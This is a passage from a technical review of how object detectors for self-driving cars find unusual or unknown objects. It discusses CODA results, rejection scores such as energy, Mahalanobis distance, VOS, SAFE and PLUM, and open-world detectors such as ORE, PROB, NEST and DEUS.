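ORE needs labelled examples to set the boundary between known and unknown objects, and the appendix lists all of CODA among the data for that step. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted ORE on the same images they used to test it. Despite this advantage, ORE flagged few of the objects.

The strict overlap rule lowers all these figures. If an IoU of 0.5 is enough, RetinaNet's recall rises from 12.8% to 23.2% and ORE's recall on uncommon classes from 3.4% to 7.6%. On the KITTI scenes, Li and colleagues also tried lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, which raised a Faster R-CNN's recall on large objects from 8.3% to 28.8%. A box with an IoU of 0.3 is a poor outline, but it could still be enough to make a car slow down for something in its lane.

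The selection also lowers the figures, because the search removed common objects that a strong detector could find. RetinaNet's AR was 10.2% on the ONCE scenes, against 12.8% on all of CODA, and Li and colleagues conclude that their search picked out especially difficult cases. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. RetinaNet did slightly better on common classes in the ONCE scenes (30.1% against 27.5%) and worse on uncommon classes, where removing already detected objects should matter least. The difference could also arise because KITTI and nuScenes come from other countries and contain a different mixture of objects.

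Measuring recall favours the detectors because it doesn't penalise false boxes, even though a car can't respond to dozens of doubtful boxes in every frame. RetinaNet produces many false boxes, and when Li and colleagues allowed only ten boxes per image, its AR fell from 12.8% to 4.8%.

The 12.8% comes from a strict test on difficult objects, using detectors that date from 2021 or earlier and were mostly trained on images from other datasets. It is therefore not an estimate of how many unusual objects a driving detector finds in traffic.

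### Later results on CODA

Researchers have since reported much higher scores on CODA2022, a larger version of the dataset. According to CODA's *Data Usage* page, it has 9,768 images with 80,180 labelled objects in 43 classes. Annotators labelled every object in the seven common classes, but labelled other objects only if they blocked or might block the road. Half of the images form a validation set with 29 of the classes, and the other half form a test set with all 43.

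*1st Place Solution for SSLAD Challenge 2022* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2022) won a competition on this test set and reached an AR of 80% on unusual objects. But the winners trained on the labelled validation images, as the rules allowed, which turned most of the "unknown" classes into known ones. Fourteen classes appear only in the test set, but the published scores don't separate them from the rest.

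Zhao and colleagues also built a version without the validation labels. It combined an ordinary detector with OpenDet, used ten million unlabelled driving images for extra training, and checked OpenDet's boxes against lidar data because some were false. The competition score is the sum of four measures, each at most 1. This version scored 2.40, and the version that learned from the validation labels scored 3.09. Part of the 2.40 came from renaming a class. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the class called "tram" in SODA10M is called "bus" in CODA, and renaming the boxes added 0.13 to their validation score.

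In the original 2022 tests, Li and colleagues took two detectors designed to learn from few examples and gave them one labelled object from each CODA class. The better detector had an AR of 6.7%. The images and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison with the competition's 80%, but the gap suggests that detectors can learn to find many of these objects once people have labelled enough of them. Developers can't label enough examples of every object that might fall off a lorry, although they can for traffic cones.

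Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal-Enhanced Objectness Learner for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving*, came close to the competition's winning recall of 80% with 5,100 labelled training images. They used image models and image-text models to teach a detector what objects in general look like. The detector reached an AR of 76.6% on unusual objects in CODA's validation images, compared with 5.3% for ORE. Both the 80% and the 76.6% ignore class labels, so they show that the detectors boxed the objects, not that they flagged them as unknown.

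*Loop Mining Large-Scale Unlabeled Data for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, 2024) reports a new best result on CODA. The method trains an ordinary and an open-set detector on unlabelled images, removes false detections of unusual objects and repeats the process. Since February 2024, the CODA website has also offered the labels for the test images. Newer scores may not be comparable if researchers used either set of labels for training or for choosing thresholds.

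## Checking the boxes a detector already draws

Box-level rejection adds a check behind an ordinary detector. The check computes a score $s$ for each box, designed to be high for objects of the known classes, and compares it with a cut-off $\tau$:

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases}\text{the detector's class} & \text{if } s \ge \tau\\ \text{unknown} & \text{if } s < \tau\end{cases}$$

An engineer can set $\tau$ using only known objects, usually so that 95% of the boxes on them pass. FPR95 is the percentage of boxes on unknown objects that also pass at that threshold, and the check flags the rest.

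### Scores from the class outputs

The simplest score is the highest class probability, or maximum softmax probability:

$$s = \max_k p_k$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the maximum softmax probability on image classifiers. Their network for handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, so the probability is a poor guide to whether the network is right. But real digits usually scored even higher, with an AUROC of 90% between digits and noise, so the score can still be useful for ranking inputs.

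The ranking is weak for road boxes. On BDD100K, with COCO photographs as the unknown objects, Du and colleagues report an AUROC of 75.9%. One reason is that softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores. The deer in the earlier example has raw scores of −2 for pedestrian, −6 for background and −7 for each of the nine other classes. A real pedestrian might have scores of 8, 4 and 3, each 10 higher, but softmax gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.93 in both cases.

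The energy score keeps the level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and use $s = -E$. Summed over the ten known classes, $-E$ is −1.9 for the deer and 8.1 for the pedestrian, so a cut-off can now separate them. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier had a confidence of 1.0 on an image of a known class and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, which it had not learned. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

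The two scores are closely related. In a classifier without a background class,

$$\log \max_k p_k = E + \max_k z_k$$

A known object tends to have a low energy and a high top score, so the two terms on the right partly cancel. Using the energy alone avoids this.

One weakness of energy is that training doesn't directly set its level, because adding the same amount to every raw score changes the energy but not the probabilities or the usual training loss. Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to lower the energy of known objects, because it raises the raw score of the correct class, which dominates the sum.

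The evidence from driving detectors is mixed. Du and colleagues found that energy cut the FPR95 for COCO from 81% to 60% but raised AUROC by less than two points. Montoya and colleagues used the same released detector and almost the same photographs, but found a lower AUROC for energy (72.4%) than for the highest probability (80.0%). The results probably differ because of details in how each group computed the scores.

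### Distance from the known classes

A check can also use the features inside the network, before the detector turns them into class scores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a score that measures how far an input's features $f$ lie from those of the nearest known class:

$$s = -\min_c\, (f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)$$

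Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ in the training data. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, describes how features usually vary within a class. The expression after the minimum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures deviations from the class average relative to that usual variation. Suppose the features are two independent numbers with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A box that differs from the pedestrian average by 3 in only the first number has a squared distance of $(3/2)^2 = 2.25$. The same difference in only the second number gives $(3/0.5)^2 = 36$.

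This can catch objects that softmax misses, because softmax can be confident even far from every class average.

In one of the 2018 experiments, on image classification, the distance caught 90.9% of unknown images while accepting 95% of known ones, against 45.6% for the best earlier method. Making small changes to each input and combining several layers of the network both added to the gain. Results on detectors are less consistent. Du and colleagues measured an AUROC of 84.9% for the distance on BDD100K with COCO, well above energy, but only 59.3% with a VOC detector, little better than guessing.

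*Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that in image classifiers, the length of a feature vector can strongly affect its Mahalanobis distance, so unknown objects with short vectors look familiar. Dividing each vector by its length before computing averages and distances lets the score detect them.

### VOS: training on synthetic outliers

VOS retrains the detector so that energy separates known from unknown objects. Du and colleagues train it with artificial examples of unknown objects, so they use no images of them. The examples are lists of features, which are easier to generate than realistic pictures.

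1. During training, VOS keeps the features of 1,000 boxes from each known class and computes the class averages and the shared covariance.
2. For each class, it draws 10,000 random feature vectors from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with that average and covariance, and keeps the least likely one. This synthetic outlier lies at the edge of the class.
3. The detector's last layer computes raw class scores for the outlier, as it would for a real box, and these give an energy.
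4. A small network $\phi$ converts energy into a probability that the box holds a known object:

$$p_{\text{known}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E)}}$$

Alongside the ordinary detection losses, training penalises low probabilities for real known objects and high probabilities for the outliers. At test time, this probability is the rejection score. VOS also learns a weight for each class in the energy sum, because some classes have far more examples than others. With fixed equal weights, the FPR95 on BDD100K with COCO rises from 44.3% to 49.3%.

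VOS reached an AUROC of 86.9% for COCO and 88.5% for OpenImages. It hardly affected detection of known classes, with an mAP of 31.3%, compared with 31.2% for the original detector.

Placing the outliers carefully added less than three points of AUROC when Du and colleagues compared several sources of outliers with a VOC detector and COCO photographs. VOS reached 88.7%, while plain Gaussian noise, unrelated to any class, reached 86.0%. Real photographs from OpenImages, used with a different training loss, reached 90.2%. Proposals that the detector had scored as background did much worse, at 77.3% or below. Du and colleagues explain that such proposals resemble the known objects too closely, which is plausible because many of them overlap part of a known object.

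The outliers that VOS generates at the edge of the "pedestrian" class may not match the features the network produces for a real unknown object, such as a deer. If the deer's features are nearly the same as a pedestrian's, the outliers will lie farther from the class than the deer does, and VOS will not have been trained to reject it.

### SAFE: a small network on sensitive layers

SAFE leaves the detector unchanged and trains a separate network to check its boxes. Wilson and colleagues take features from four layers of the backbone, the convolutional network that first processes the image. They chose layers that lie on residual connections and are followed by batch normalisation. Residual connections carry a block's input past its other layers, which helps preserve differences between images. Batch normalisation rescales features with averages and variances computed on the training data.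 These statistics don't fit unfamiliar inputs, so such inputs can produce unusually large values.

The small network needs examples of something abnormal, and Wilson and colleagues make them by altering the training images:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows how changing each pixel would affect the detector's error $J$. The formula shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction increases the error. SAFE collects features from the same boxes in the clean and altered images, joins the features from the four layers into one vector per box, and trains the small network to tell clean boxes from altered ones. The network then scores boxes in new images.

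On BDD100K, SAFE had an AUROC of 89.0% and an FPR95 of 32.6% for COCO, and an AUROC of 94.6% and an FPR95 of 16.0% for OpenImages. The choice of layers matters, but the exact choice matters less than the theory suggests. With a VOC detector and OpenImages, the four chosen layers had an AUROC of 92.3%, against 73.0% for random sets of 16 other layers. But using all 12 residual connections gave 91.3%, and with COCO they slightly outperformed the chosen four.

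A more basic doubt comes from SAFE's training, which uses distorted images of familiar objects as its abnormal examples. An unfamiliar object such as a deer can appear in a perfectly clean image. A network trained this way may be responding to image quality or style. This would fit the background check on the photograph benchmark, where SAFE separated the two sets of images almost as well on boxes without objects.

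### PLUM: comparing like with like

Lee and colleagues published PLUM in November 2026. It also uses the Mahalanobis distance, though its lead author is not the Lee behind the Mahalanobis score. PLUM needs no training or examples of unknown objects, and it leaves the detector's boxes and labels unchanged. The Faster R-CNN version works as follows.

**Pooling.** PLUM takes the output of the last backbone stage, which has 2,048 features at each position. It lays a 7-by-7 grid over the proposal box from which the detector classified the object, samples the features in each cell and averages the 49 results. The average mostly describes the object, though each feature also carries some information from outside the box. It doesn't depend much on where in the box the object sits. PLUM then divides this average vector by its length, as in *Mahalanobis++*, to get a unit vector $z$.

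**Distance.** The detector runs on 10,000 BDD100K training images, and PLUM uses half of them to compute an average vector $\mu_c$ for each class the detector predicts. With so many features, the estimated covariance is unreliable, so PLUM blends it with a simple matrix that treats all features as independent and equally variable. With $\hat\Sigma$ for the result, the raw score is

$$s = -\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

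The minimum runs over all classes, so the detector's own label for the new box plays no part.

**Ranking.** PLUM sorts boxes into eight groups, by four size levels and by whether the box touches the edge of the image. At the detector's input size, the boundaries between size levels correspond to squares with sides of 112, 224 and 448 pixels. A quarter of the training images serve to fit a line for how the score changes with box area inside each group, and PLUM subtracts this trend to get an adjusted score $S$. The last quarter supplies the reference boxes. If a group has $n$ reference boxes with adjusted scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the final value for a new box is

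$$u = \frac{1 + \text{number of } r_i \le S}{n+1}$$

Suppose a small box away from the edge has 999 reference boxes in its group, and 19 of them score no higher than it does. Then $u = 20/1000 = 0.02$, and a check set to 5% flags the box. In one example, a VOC detector called a giraffe a horse with a confidence of 0.96. That box had a $u$ of 0.002, while the box for a real horse had a $u$ of 0.92.

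The grouping matters because known objects of different sizes can have very different distances. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Small known objects have distances around 10, large ones have distances around 0, and unknown objects' distances are 2 higher at either size. A single cut-off that keeps 95% of all known boxes is 11.3, which flags 76% of the small unknown objects and none of the large ones. Separate cut-offs for each size flag 64% of the unknown objects in each group.

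### Results on BDD100K

The next table gives Lee and colleagues' results on the photograph benchmark, which has known flaws. Each pair of numbers is for COCO and OpenImages. The comparison leaves out methods that use a second, larger model, such as SAM3-O2D2.

| Method | Retrains the detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | No | 75.9%, 77.1% | 80.8%, 79.0% |
| Energy | No | 77.5%, 79.2% | 60.0%, 56.0% |
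| Mahalanobis distance, usual layer | No | 88.1%, 87.1% | 57.0%, 59.5% |
| VOS | Yes | 86.5%, 88.7% | 45.9%, 37.0% |
| SAFE | No | 92.0%, 95.3% | 23.9%, 14.0% |
| PLUM | No | 95.1%, 97.5% | 24.4%, 13.9% |

PLUM has the highest AUROC, but at the usual cut-off SAFE catches practically the same share of boxes. The background check is a stronger reason to prefer PLUM over SAFE on road images, because SAFE did far worse there. The ideal AUROC in that check is 50%. On BDD100K, PLUM was 4 to 6 points from that ideal, energy was 14 to 15, and the usual Mahalanobis distance was 14 to 27.

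Lee and colleagues also shifted the sides of every box at random, which left an average IoU of 0.64 between the new boxes and the old ones. On BDD100K, this lowered PLUM's AUROC by at most 0.3 points, but lowered that of the usual Mahalanobis distance by more than 15. Tolerating inaccurate boxes is especially important for unknown objects, because a detector that has never learned to outline a mattress will probably box it loosely.

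### Which layer to measure

The usual Mahalanobis score for Faster R-CNN uses features from the end of the classification stage. Lee and colleagues applied PLUM's distance and ranking to other layers of the BDD100K detector. The values are averages over COCO and OpenImages.

| Source of the features | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone, earliest stage tested | 89.6% | 51.6% |
| Backbone, next stage | 92.3% | 38.9% |
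| Backbone, second-to-last stage | 94.9% | 30.0% |
| Backbone, last stage (PLUM) | 96.3% | 19.1% |
| Classification stage, first layer | 88.2% | 62.0% |
| Classification stage, second layer | 86.6% | 70.2% |
| Raw class scores | 84.1% | 55.2% |

Results improve through the backbone and then drop. According to the paper, this is because early layers describe local patterns such as edges, while the layers after the backbone serve only to find and separate the known classes. For example, antlers don't help tell a pedestrian from a bus, so the classification stage can discard them without any loss in training. In Deformable DETR, the backbone also did better than the later layers, with an AUROC of 94.4% against 87.6%.

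On BDD100K, with a single ranking for all boxes, moving from the second classification layer to the last backbone stage raised AUROC from 87.8% to 94.4%. PLUM's ranking, which uses groups and trend lines, added only another 1.9 points but cut FPR95 from 38.8% to 19.1%. With the VOC detector, changing the layer alone added 15.7 points of AUROC, changing the ranking alone added 6.5, and changing both added 34.5. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance probably did so badly on VOC because it lacked both changes.

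### False alarms in the worst group

A check that rejects 5% of known boxes overall can reject a much larger share of one kind. When all BDD100K boxes were ranked together, the share of known boxes rejected ranged from 0% in the best group to 36.6% in the worst. PLUM's ranking narrowed the range to 2.6–5.8%. Grouping boxes by size alone left the worst group at 36.2%, so the improvement came from also separating boxes at the image edge.

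Small boxes at the edge of the image seem to be the worst group. They include road users just coming into view, but they make up only about 2% of known boxes, so an average over all boxes would hide the problem. PLUM still rejects about 5% of all known boxes, so it doesn't reduce the total number of false alarms, but it spreads them evenly across groups.

PLUM's ranking also comes with a mathematical bound. For a known object in a given group $g$ and any chosen level $\alpha$,

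$$P(u \le \alpha \mid \text{known object, group } g) \le \alpha$$

The bound holds if the new box's score is *exchangeable* with the reference scores, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely. With 999 reference boxes, a new known box then has a 50-in-1,000 chance of being among the 50 lowest, which is the 5% level. The argument works for any score and any distribution of scores. The bound limits false alarms on known objects but does not guarantee how many unknown objects the check will catch.

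Exchangeability is a hard condition to meet in driving. The reference boxes come from the detector's training images, and the detector may handle those objects better than new ones. Boxes in the same image also depend on each other. If the reference images were taken on clear days and the detector is then used in snow, ordinary cars may get unusually low scores and cause more false alarms than the bound allows.

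Lee and colleagues therefore add a bound that doesn't need the assumption. The false-alarm rate in a group is at most $\alpha + \delta$, where $\delta$ measures how much more often known boxes from new images fall below a low score than the reference boxes do. On BDD100K validation images, $\delta$ was at most 5.2 points in any group with PLUM, compared with 49.1 points for a single ranking. An engineer can measure $\delta$ using only labelled known objects, but would have to measure it again for snow.

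Some groups are also too small for a strict cut-off. The two groups with the largest boxes had only 68 and 97 reference boxes. With 68 references, the lowest possible $u$ is 1/69, or 1.4%, so a 1% cut-off can never flag anything in that group. A large box often means a nearby object, so these groups need more reference images before anyone tightens the cut-off.

### Unknown objects that look familiar

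PLUM fails when an unknown object's features lie close to those of a known class. In one picture, a VOC detector labels a zebra "horse", and both PLUM and a test with a single cut-off accept the box. PLUM flagged other zebras, and Lee and colleagues chose the pictures as illustrations, so the pictures don't show how often PLUM makes this mistake.

The same mistake can't occur in BDD100K because it has no horse class. An electric scooter could cause a similar mistake because it resembles the vehicles in the "motor" class, but the benchmark's photographs hardly test such cases.

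Objects cut off by the image edge can also be harder to judge, probably because the check has less to measure when an object is only partly visible. For small boxes on BDD100K with COCO, PLUM's AUROC was 95.9% away from the edge and 90.5% at the edge.

### The ceiling set by missing boxes

However good the score is, it applies only to boxes that exist. If a test contains 100 unknown objects and the detector boxes 20 of them, a check that catches 75% of those flags 15. Another 5 stay absorbed and 80 stay ignored:

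$$\text{flagged share} = \text{boxed share} \times \text{caught share} = 0.20 \times 0.75 = 0.15$$

The 75% is close to PLUM's result for COCO at the usual cut-off. A perfect check would raise the number of objects flagged from 15 to 20. If the detector boxed 40 of the 100 objects instead, the same 75% check would flag 30.

Real results show the same limit. Montoya and colleagues tested several scores on an RT-DETR detector trained on BDD100K, using photographs from OpenImages. The highest class probability had an AUROC of 85.1% and flagged 10.1% of the labelled unknown objects. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 99.7% and almost no unknown object kept a known label, but only 14.9% of the unknown objects were flagged. The detector had missed nearly all the others, about 85% of the total.

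The limit is even lower for Faster R-CNN, which boxed only 4–5% of the labelled unknown objects in such photographs. If PLUM flagged three quarters of those boxes, it would flag 3–4% of the objects.

Lowering the detector's confidence threshold raises the limit on how many unknown objects the check can find, but it also lets through more doubtful boxes on known objects and background. PLUM's reference boxes would therefore have to come from the detector at the new threshold. A lower threshold doesn't help with objects that the proposal stage has already dropped.

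## Training a detector to box unknown objects

A rejection check can flag an unknown object, such as a mattress, only if the detector has already drawn a box around it. Researchers have to change what the detector learns to get boxes around objects it misses.

Joseph and colleagues built ORE, an early method, and the benchmark that most later methods use. The benchmark contains only general photographs and has four stages. In stage 1, the detector learns the 20 VOC classes, and the other 60 COCO classes count as unknown. Each later stage makes 20 of these known, so stage 4 has no unknown objects. Later papers call the benchmark M-OWODB and compare detectors mainly by unknown recall.

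The stages also test whether a detector forgets earlier classes. When an ordinary Faster R-CNN learned the stage 2 classes, its mAP on the first 20 classes fell from 56.2% to 4.1%. A short round of training on a small stored set, with at least 50 labelled objects per class, raised it to 51.1%.

### Labels from the detector itself

ORE makes its own examples of unknown objects. While training a Faster R-CNN, it takes the proposals that overlap no labelled object, ranks them by objectness and gives the top few the pseudo-label "unknown".

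It then trains the network to keep the classes apart. For each class $i$, including "unknown", ORE stores an average feature vector $p_i$. A box of class $c$ with features $f$ adds a penalty for every class:

$$\ell(f,p_i)=\begin{cases}D(f,p_i) & \text{if } i=c\\ \max(0,\ \Delta-D(f,p_i)) & \text{if } i\neq c\end{cases}$$

Here $D$ is a distance and $\Delta$ is a margin. With a margin of 10, a pedestrian box at distance 3 from the pedestrian average, 4 from the "unknown" average and 12 from the bus average gets penalties of 3, 6 and 0. Training therefore pushes the box away from the "unknown" average but not from the bus average.

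At test time, ORE flags a box as unknown if its energy fits the curve for unknown objects better than the curve for known ones. Joseph and colleagues fitted both curves using a small validation set with labels for known and unknown objects. In stage 1, an ordinary Faster R-CNN had an A-OSE of 13,396. Pseudo-labels and the separation penalty lowered it only to 12,064, and adding the energy step lowered it to 8,234, so ORE depends heavily on a few labeled unknown objects. It still misses most unknown objects. Heo, Park and Park (2026), in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection*, list its unknown recall in stage 1 as 4.9%.

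OW-DETR builds on Deformable DETR, which turns each of a fixed set of feature vectors, called queries, into a box. Training matches some queries to labelled objects. According to *PROB* (2022), the paper on a later detector, OW-DETR then averages the backbone's activation inside each unmatched box, instead of using objectness, and labels the five boxes with the highest averages "unknown". Every training image gets five of these labels, even one that shows an empty road. Unknown recall in stage 1 rose to 7.5%.

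Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, object that this fixed rule can't guarantee that training moves in the right direction. Their detector adds candidates from selective search, an older algorithm that merges similar neighbouring patches of an image without learning any classes. It also adapts how it chooses pseudo-labels during training. CAT reached 23.7%.

Ammar and colleagues went further in OW-DETR++ and took the choice of regions away from the detector altogether:

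1. DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, computes a feature vector for each small patch of a training image.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar patches, and the method discards the largest group as background.
3. A second, finer clustering divides the image into regions. The method keeps regions to which DINOv2 gives more than the image's average attention.
4. The method draws boxes around the largest separate parts of each region, at most three per region. It drops boxes whose IoU with a labelled object exceeds 0.3, and the rest become pseudo-labels.

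An image can now have many pseudo-labels or none. On a mixture of VOC and COCO photographs, OW-DETR flagged 13.4% of the unknown objects. Using DINOv2's activations in the old rule raised this to 28.4%, and the full procedure to 36.0%. A-OSE fell from 41,643 to 13,470.

### A circular definition of "object"

ORE learns to detect unknown objects from regions that its proposal stage already scores as object-like. This improves detection of objects it could nearly find already, but not of those with the lowest scores. For example, a training image might contain an unlabelled traffic cone with an objectness of 0.6 and an unlabelled ladder with 0.05. The cone gets a pseudo-label, and the detector becomes better at finding cones. The ladder is treated as background, so training lowers its objectness further and makes it even less likely to get a pseudo-label later.

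Heo and colleagues add that the selection often picks parts of known objects or real background. The detector then trains on its own mistaken labels. *O1O* (2024) also describes pseudo-labels from the proposal stage as biased towards the known classes.

One measurement suggests that the bias may be mild for everyday objects. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* introduces UNKAD, which also takes pseudo-labels from the proposal stage. It keeps an unlabelled region only if its objectness is more than one standard deviation above the average for regions on labelled objects. Before choosing this rule, the researchers measured the objectness that an ordinary Faster R-CNN gave to proposals in general photographs. It averaged 0.98 for known objects and 0.97 for unknown ones. But these averages appear to include only objects that already had a matching proposal, so they don't cover those that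 the proposal stage missed. UNKAD flagged only 5.2% of unknown objects.

OW-DETR++ relies less on known classes to find unknown objects because it uses DINOv2, which was trained without class labels. It still needs a threshold for separating one object from another, which Ammar and colleagues set from the distances between VOC classes. It also discards the largest group of image regions as background, which suits photographs with one subject better than road scenes. If the largest group is the road surface, buildings and trees can remain as candidate objects.

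### Learning objectness without pseudo-labels

OpenDet, from *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection*, makes the known classes compact to leave room for unknown objects and learns the probability that a box is unknown. It lowered A-OSE by 25–35% compared with earlier methods on general photographs. This mostly addresses absorption. On Ammar and colleagues' mixture of VOC and COCO photographs, OpenDet had the lowest A-OSE of the seven detectors compared, at 3,712, but flagged fewer than half as many unknown objects as OW-DETR++.

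PROB learns what the known classes have in common. It fits a single Gaussian distribution to the features of queries that match labelled objects, whatever their class. With $\mu$ for the mean and $\Sigma$ for the covariance, the objectness of a query with features $q$ is

$$\text{objectness}(q)=e^{-(q-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(q-\mu)}$$

A squared distance of 0.5 from the mean gives an objectness of 0.61, and a squared distance of 3 gives 0.05. A box can therefore have a high objectness without resembling any one known class. PROB flagged 19.4% of unknown objects in stage 1 without pseudo-labels. PROB still learns objectness entirely from labelled objects, so it treats an unknown object far from all of them as background.

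*Beyond Known Objects*, from May 2026, takes a detector that someone else has already trained and looks for objectness in its last hidden layer. The method, NAN-SPOT, computes a number called the negative-aware norm from the features $z$ of each box:

$$\text{NAN}(z)=\frac{\sum_i |z_i|}{\text{number of } z_i > 0}$$

The features (3, 0, 1, 0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) both sum to 6. The first set has three active units, so its norm is 6/3 = 2, and the second has six, so its norm is 6/6 = 1. A high norm means that a few units respond strongly, which the researchers found more often for objects than for background. High norms also occur for tiny fragments and for boxes along the image edge, so NAN-SPOT combines the norm with the box's class confidence, its size and two distances from the image edge. A small classifier, such as a random forest, turns these five numbers into an objectness score.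 A box with high objectness and a class confidence below 0.25 gets the label "unknown".

The next table compares it with three detectors on COCO-Open, the relabelled version of COCO-Mixed. In this comparison, all 80 COCO classes are known, and recall is average recall (AR), which is stricter than the recall used on M-OWODB.

| Detector | Unknown recall | A-OSE | mAP on known classes | Training time in GPU hours |
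|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 13.5% | 3,755 | 45.7% | 323 |
| CAT | 9.6% | 4,131 | 49.9% | 476 |
| PROB | 37.6% | 1,855 | 48.4% | 140 |
| NAN-SPOT, random forest | 39.2% | 308 | 49.3% | 0.02 |

The 0.02 hours, a little over a minute, exclude the training of the original detector. NAN-SPOT also has an advantage over the other methods because its classifier learned from about 400 photographs in which people had labelled unknown objects. The norm contributes only a small part of the result. Without it, recall is 37.4%, almost the same as PROB's. A detector with 80 known classes may already contain much of what it needs to recognise objects in general. A driving detector with ten classes has less to draw on, and the only road results for NAN-SPOT are three example pictures from CODA.

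CAT beats PROB on M-OWODB but finds only about a quarter as many unknown objects as PROB on COCO-Open. Rankings on one set of photographs evidently don't carry over to another, and they are even less likely to carry over to road scenes.

### Boxes lost in the final selection

Zhang and colleagues traced all 15,704 unknown objects in the stage 1 test of M-OWODB through their detector, NEST, to find the point at which a detector loses unknown objects. NEST, published in November 2026, starts from random boxes and refines them in six steps.

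With outputs for known classes only, the detector drew a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 around 67.3% of the unknown objects. It gave all of these a known label, and labelled 66% of the trucks "car". Zhang and colleagues then added a "not known" output for everything outside the known classes, including background. The detector now gave almost no unknown object a known label, but it found only 0.5% of them. For 61.1% of the unknown objects, it drew a good box with the right label but discarded it, because it keeps only 100 boxes per image and background boxes scored higher. The median "not known" score was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects. Unlike a patch of grass, a zebra looks a little like a horse, a known class, which would explain why unknown objects scored lower.

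NEST therefore chooses the 100 boxes with a separate score, which estimates how well a box fits an object. For each box $i$, training compares the score $s_i$ with $\text{IoU}_i$, the box's highest IoU with any labelled object:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}|s_i-\text{IoU}_i|,\qquad P=\{i:\text{IoU}_i>0.3\}$$

Restricting the loss to boxes in $P$ matters most. A perfect box around an unlabelled zebra has an IoU of 0 with every labelled object, so a loss over all boxes would train the detector to score it as low as a box around grass. The restriction prevents this by leaving such boxes out of the loss. In a test with five hidden VOC classes, recall on unknown objects was 60% when the loss included every box and above 70% with the restriction.

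The new score raised recall in the traced test from 0.5% to 43.5%. Reversing the old ranking alone, so that boxes with a low "not known" score came first, raised it to 37.6%. Much of the problem was therefore a bad rule for choosing boxes, which could be fixed without a better way to identify objects.

NEST's largest lead comes from the benchmark that assigns COCO's classes to stages at random. In stage 1, NEST flagged 42.5% of unknown objects, compared with 14.4% for OrthogonalDet, the next-best detector. But NEST also drew more "unknown" boxes. When Zhang and colleagues kept only as many of NEST's boxes as OrthogonalDet drew, 12.1 per image, NEST's recall dropped to 20.7%. About three quarters of the 28-point lead therefore came from drawing more boxes. In stage 3, OrthogonalDet drew 53.1 "unknown" boxes per image, and with the same number of boxes NEST still led by 37.2% to 22.8%. NEST's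 ranking therefore helps most when the detector is allowed to draw many boxes.

DEUS, the detector by Heo and colleagues, reports higher recall still. It sets up two groups of 64 fixed directions in the space of features, one group for known objects and one for unknown. For a box with features $f$, it computes how strongly $f$ points along each group:

$$s_k=\log\sum_{i=1}^{64}e^{w_i\cdot f},\qquad s_u=\log\sum_{i=1}^{64}e^{v_i\cdot f}$$

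The $w_i$ are the known directions and the $v_i$ are the unknown ones. Training makes $s_k$ exceed $s_u$ by a margin for labelled objects, does the reverse for pseudo-labelled ones, and keeps background near the border between the two. This gives unknown objects their own region, whereas ORE's energy measures only how poorly a box fits the known classes. The pseudo-labels still come from the detector, so the circularity remains.

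The table gives results on M-OWODB. The mAP column is for stage 1.

| Detector | Unknown recall, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | mAP on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 4.9% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 56.0% |
| OW-DETR | 7.5% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 59.2% |
| PROB | 19.4% | 17.4% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| CAT | 23.7% | 19.1% | 24.4% | 60.0% |
| OrthogonalDet | 24.6% | 26.3% | 29.1% | 61.3% |
| PROB, corrected labels | 28.3% | 26.4% | 29.3% | 66.4% |
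| OrthogonalDet, corrected labels | 36.3% | 30.2% | 28.7% | 65.1% |
| NEST | 43.5% | 31.0% | 36.4% | 62.4% |
| DEUS | 65.1% | 66.2% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

The corrected rows exist because the benchmark contained duplicate labels, which Heo and colleagues credit *O1O* with finding. Correcting the labels raised OrthogonalDet's stage 1 recall by almost 12 points with no change to the method. Zhang and colleagues took their rivals' scores on M-OWODB from the original papers, so NEST's lead there may be partly an artefact. Their comparison on shuffled classes is more reliable because they trained all three detectors themselves.

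The DEUS paper makes a cleaner comparison, testing the same detector with and without the two groups of directions. Adding them raised stage 1 recall by 28 points, from 36.8%. But Zhang and colleagues left DEUS out of their table because, judging by its description, it doesn't limit each image to a fixed number of boxes. Some of the gain may have come from extra boxes, which never lower recall.

### False alarms and lost known objects

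Few of these papers measure precision. UNKAD does, and its precision on unknown objects was 2.8%, or about one correct box in 35. Some of the other 34 probably covered unlabelled objects, but a car that braked for all of them would be unusable. OrthogonalDet's 53 "unknown" boxes per image are also far too many for a car to act on, given that COCO photographs average about seven labelled objects of all classes.

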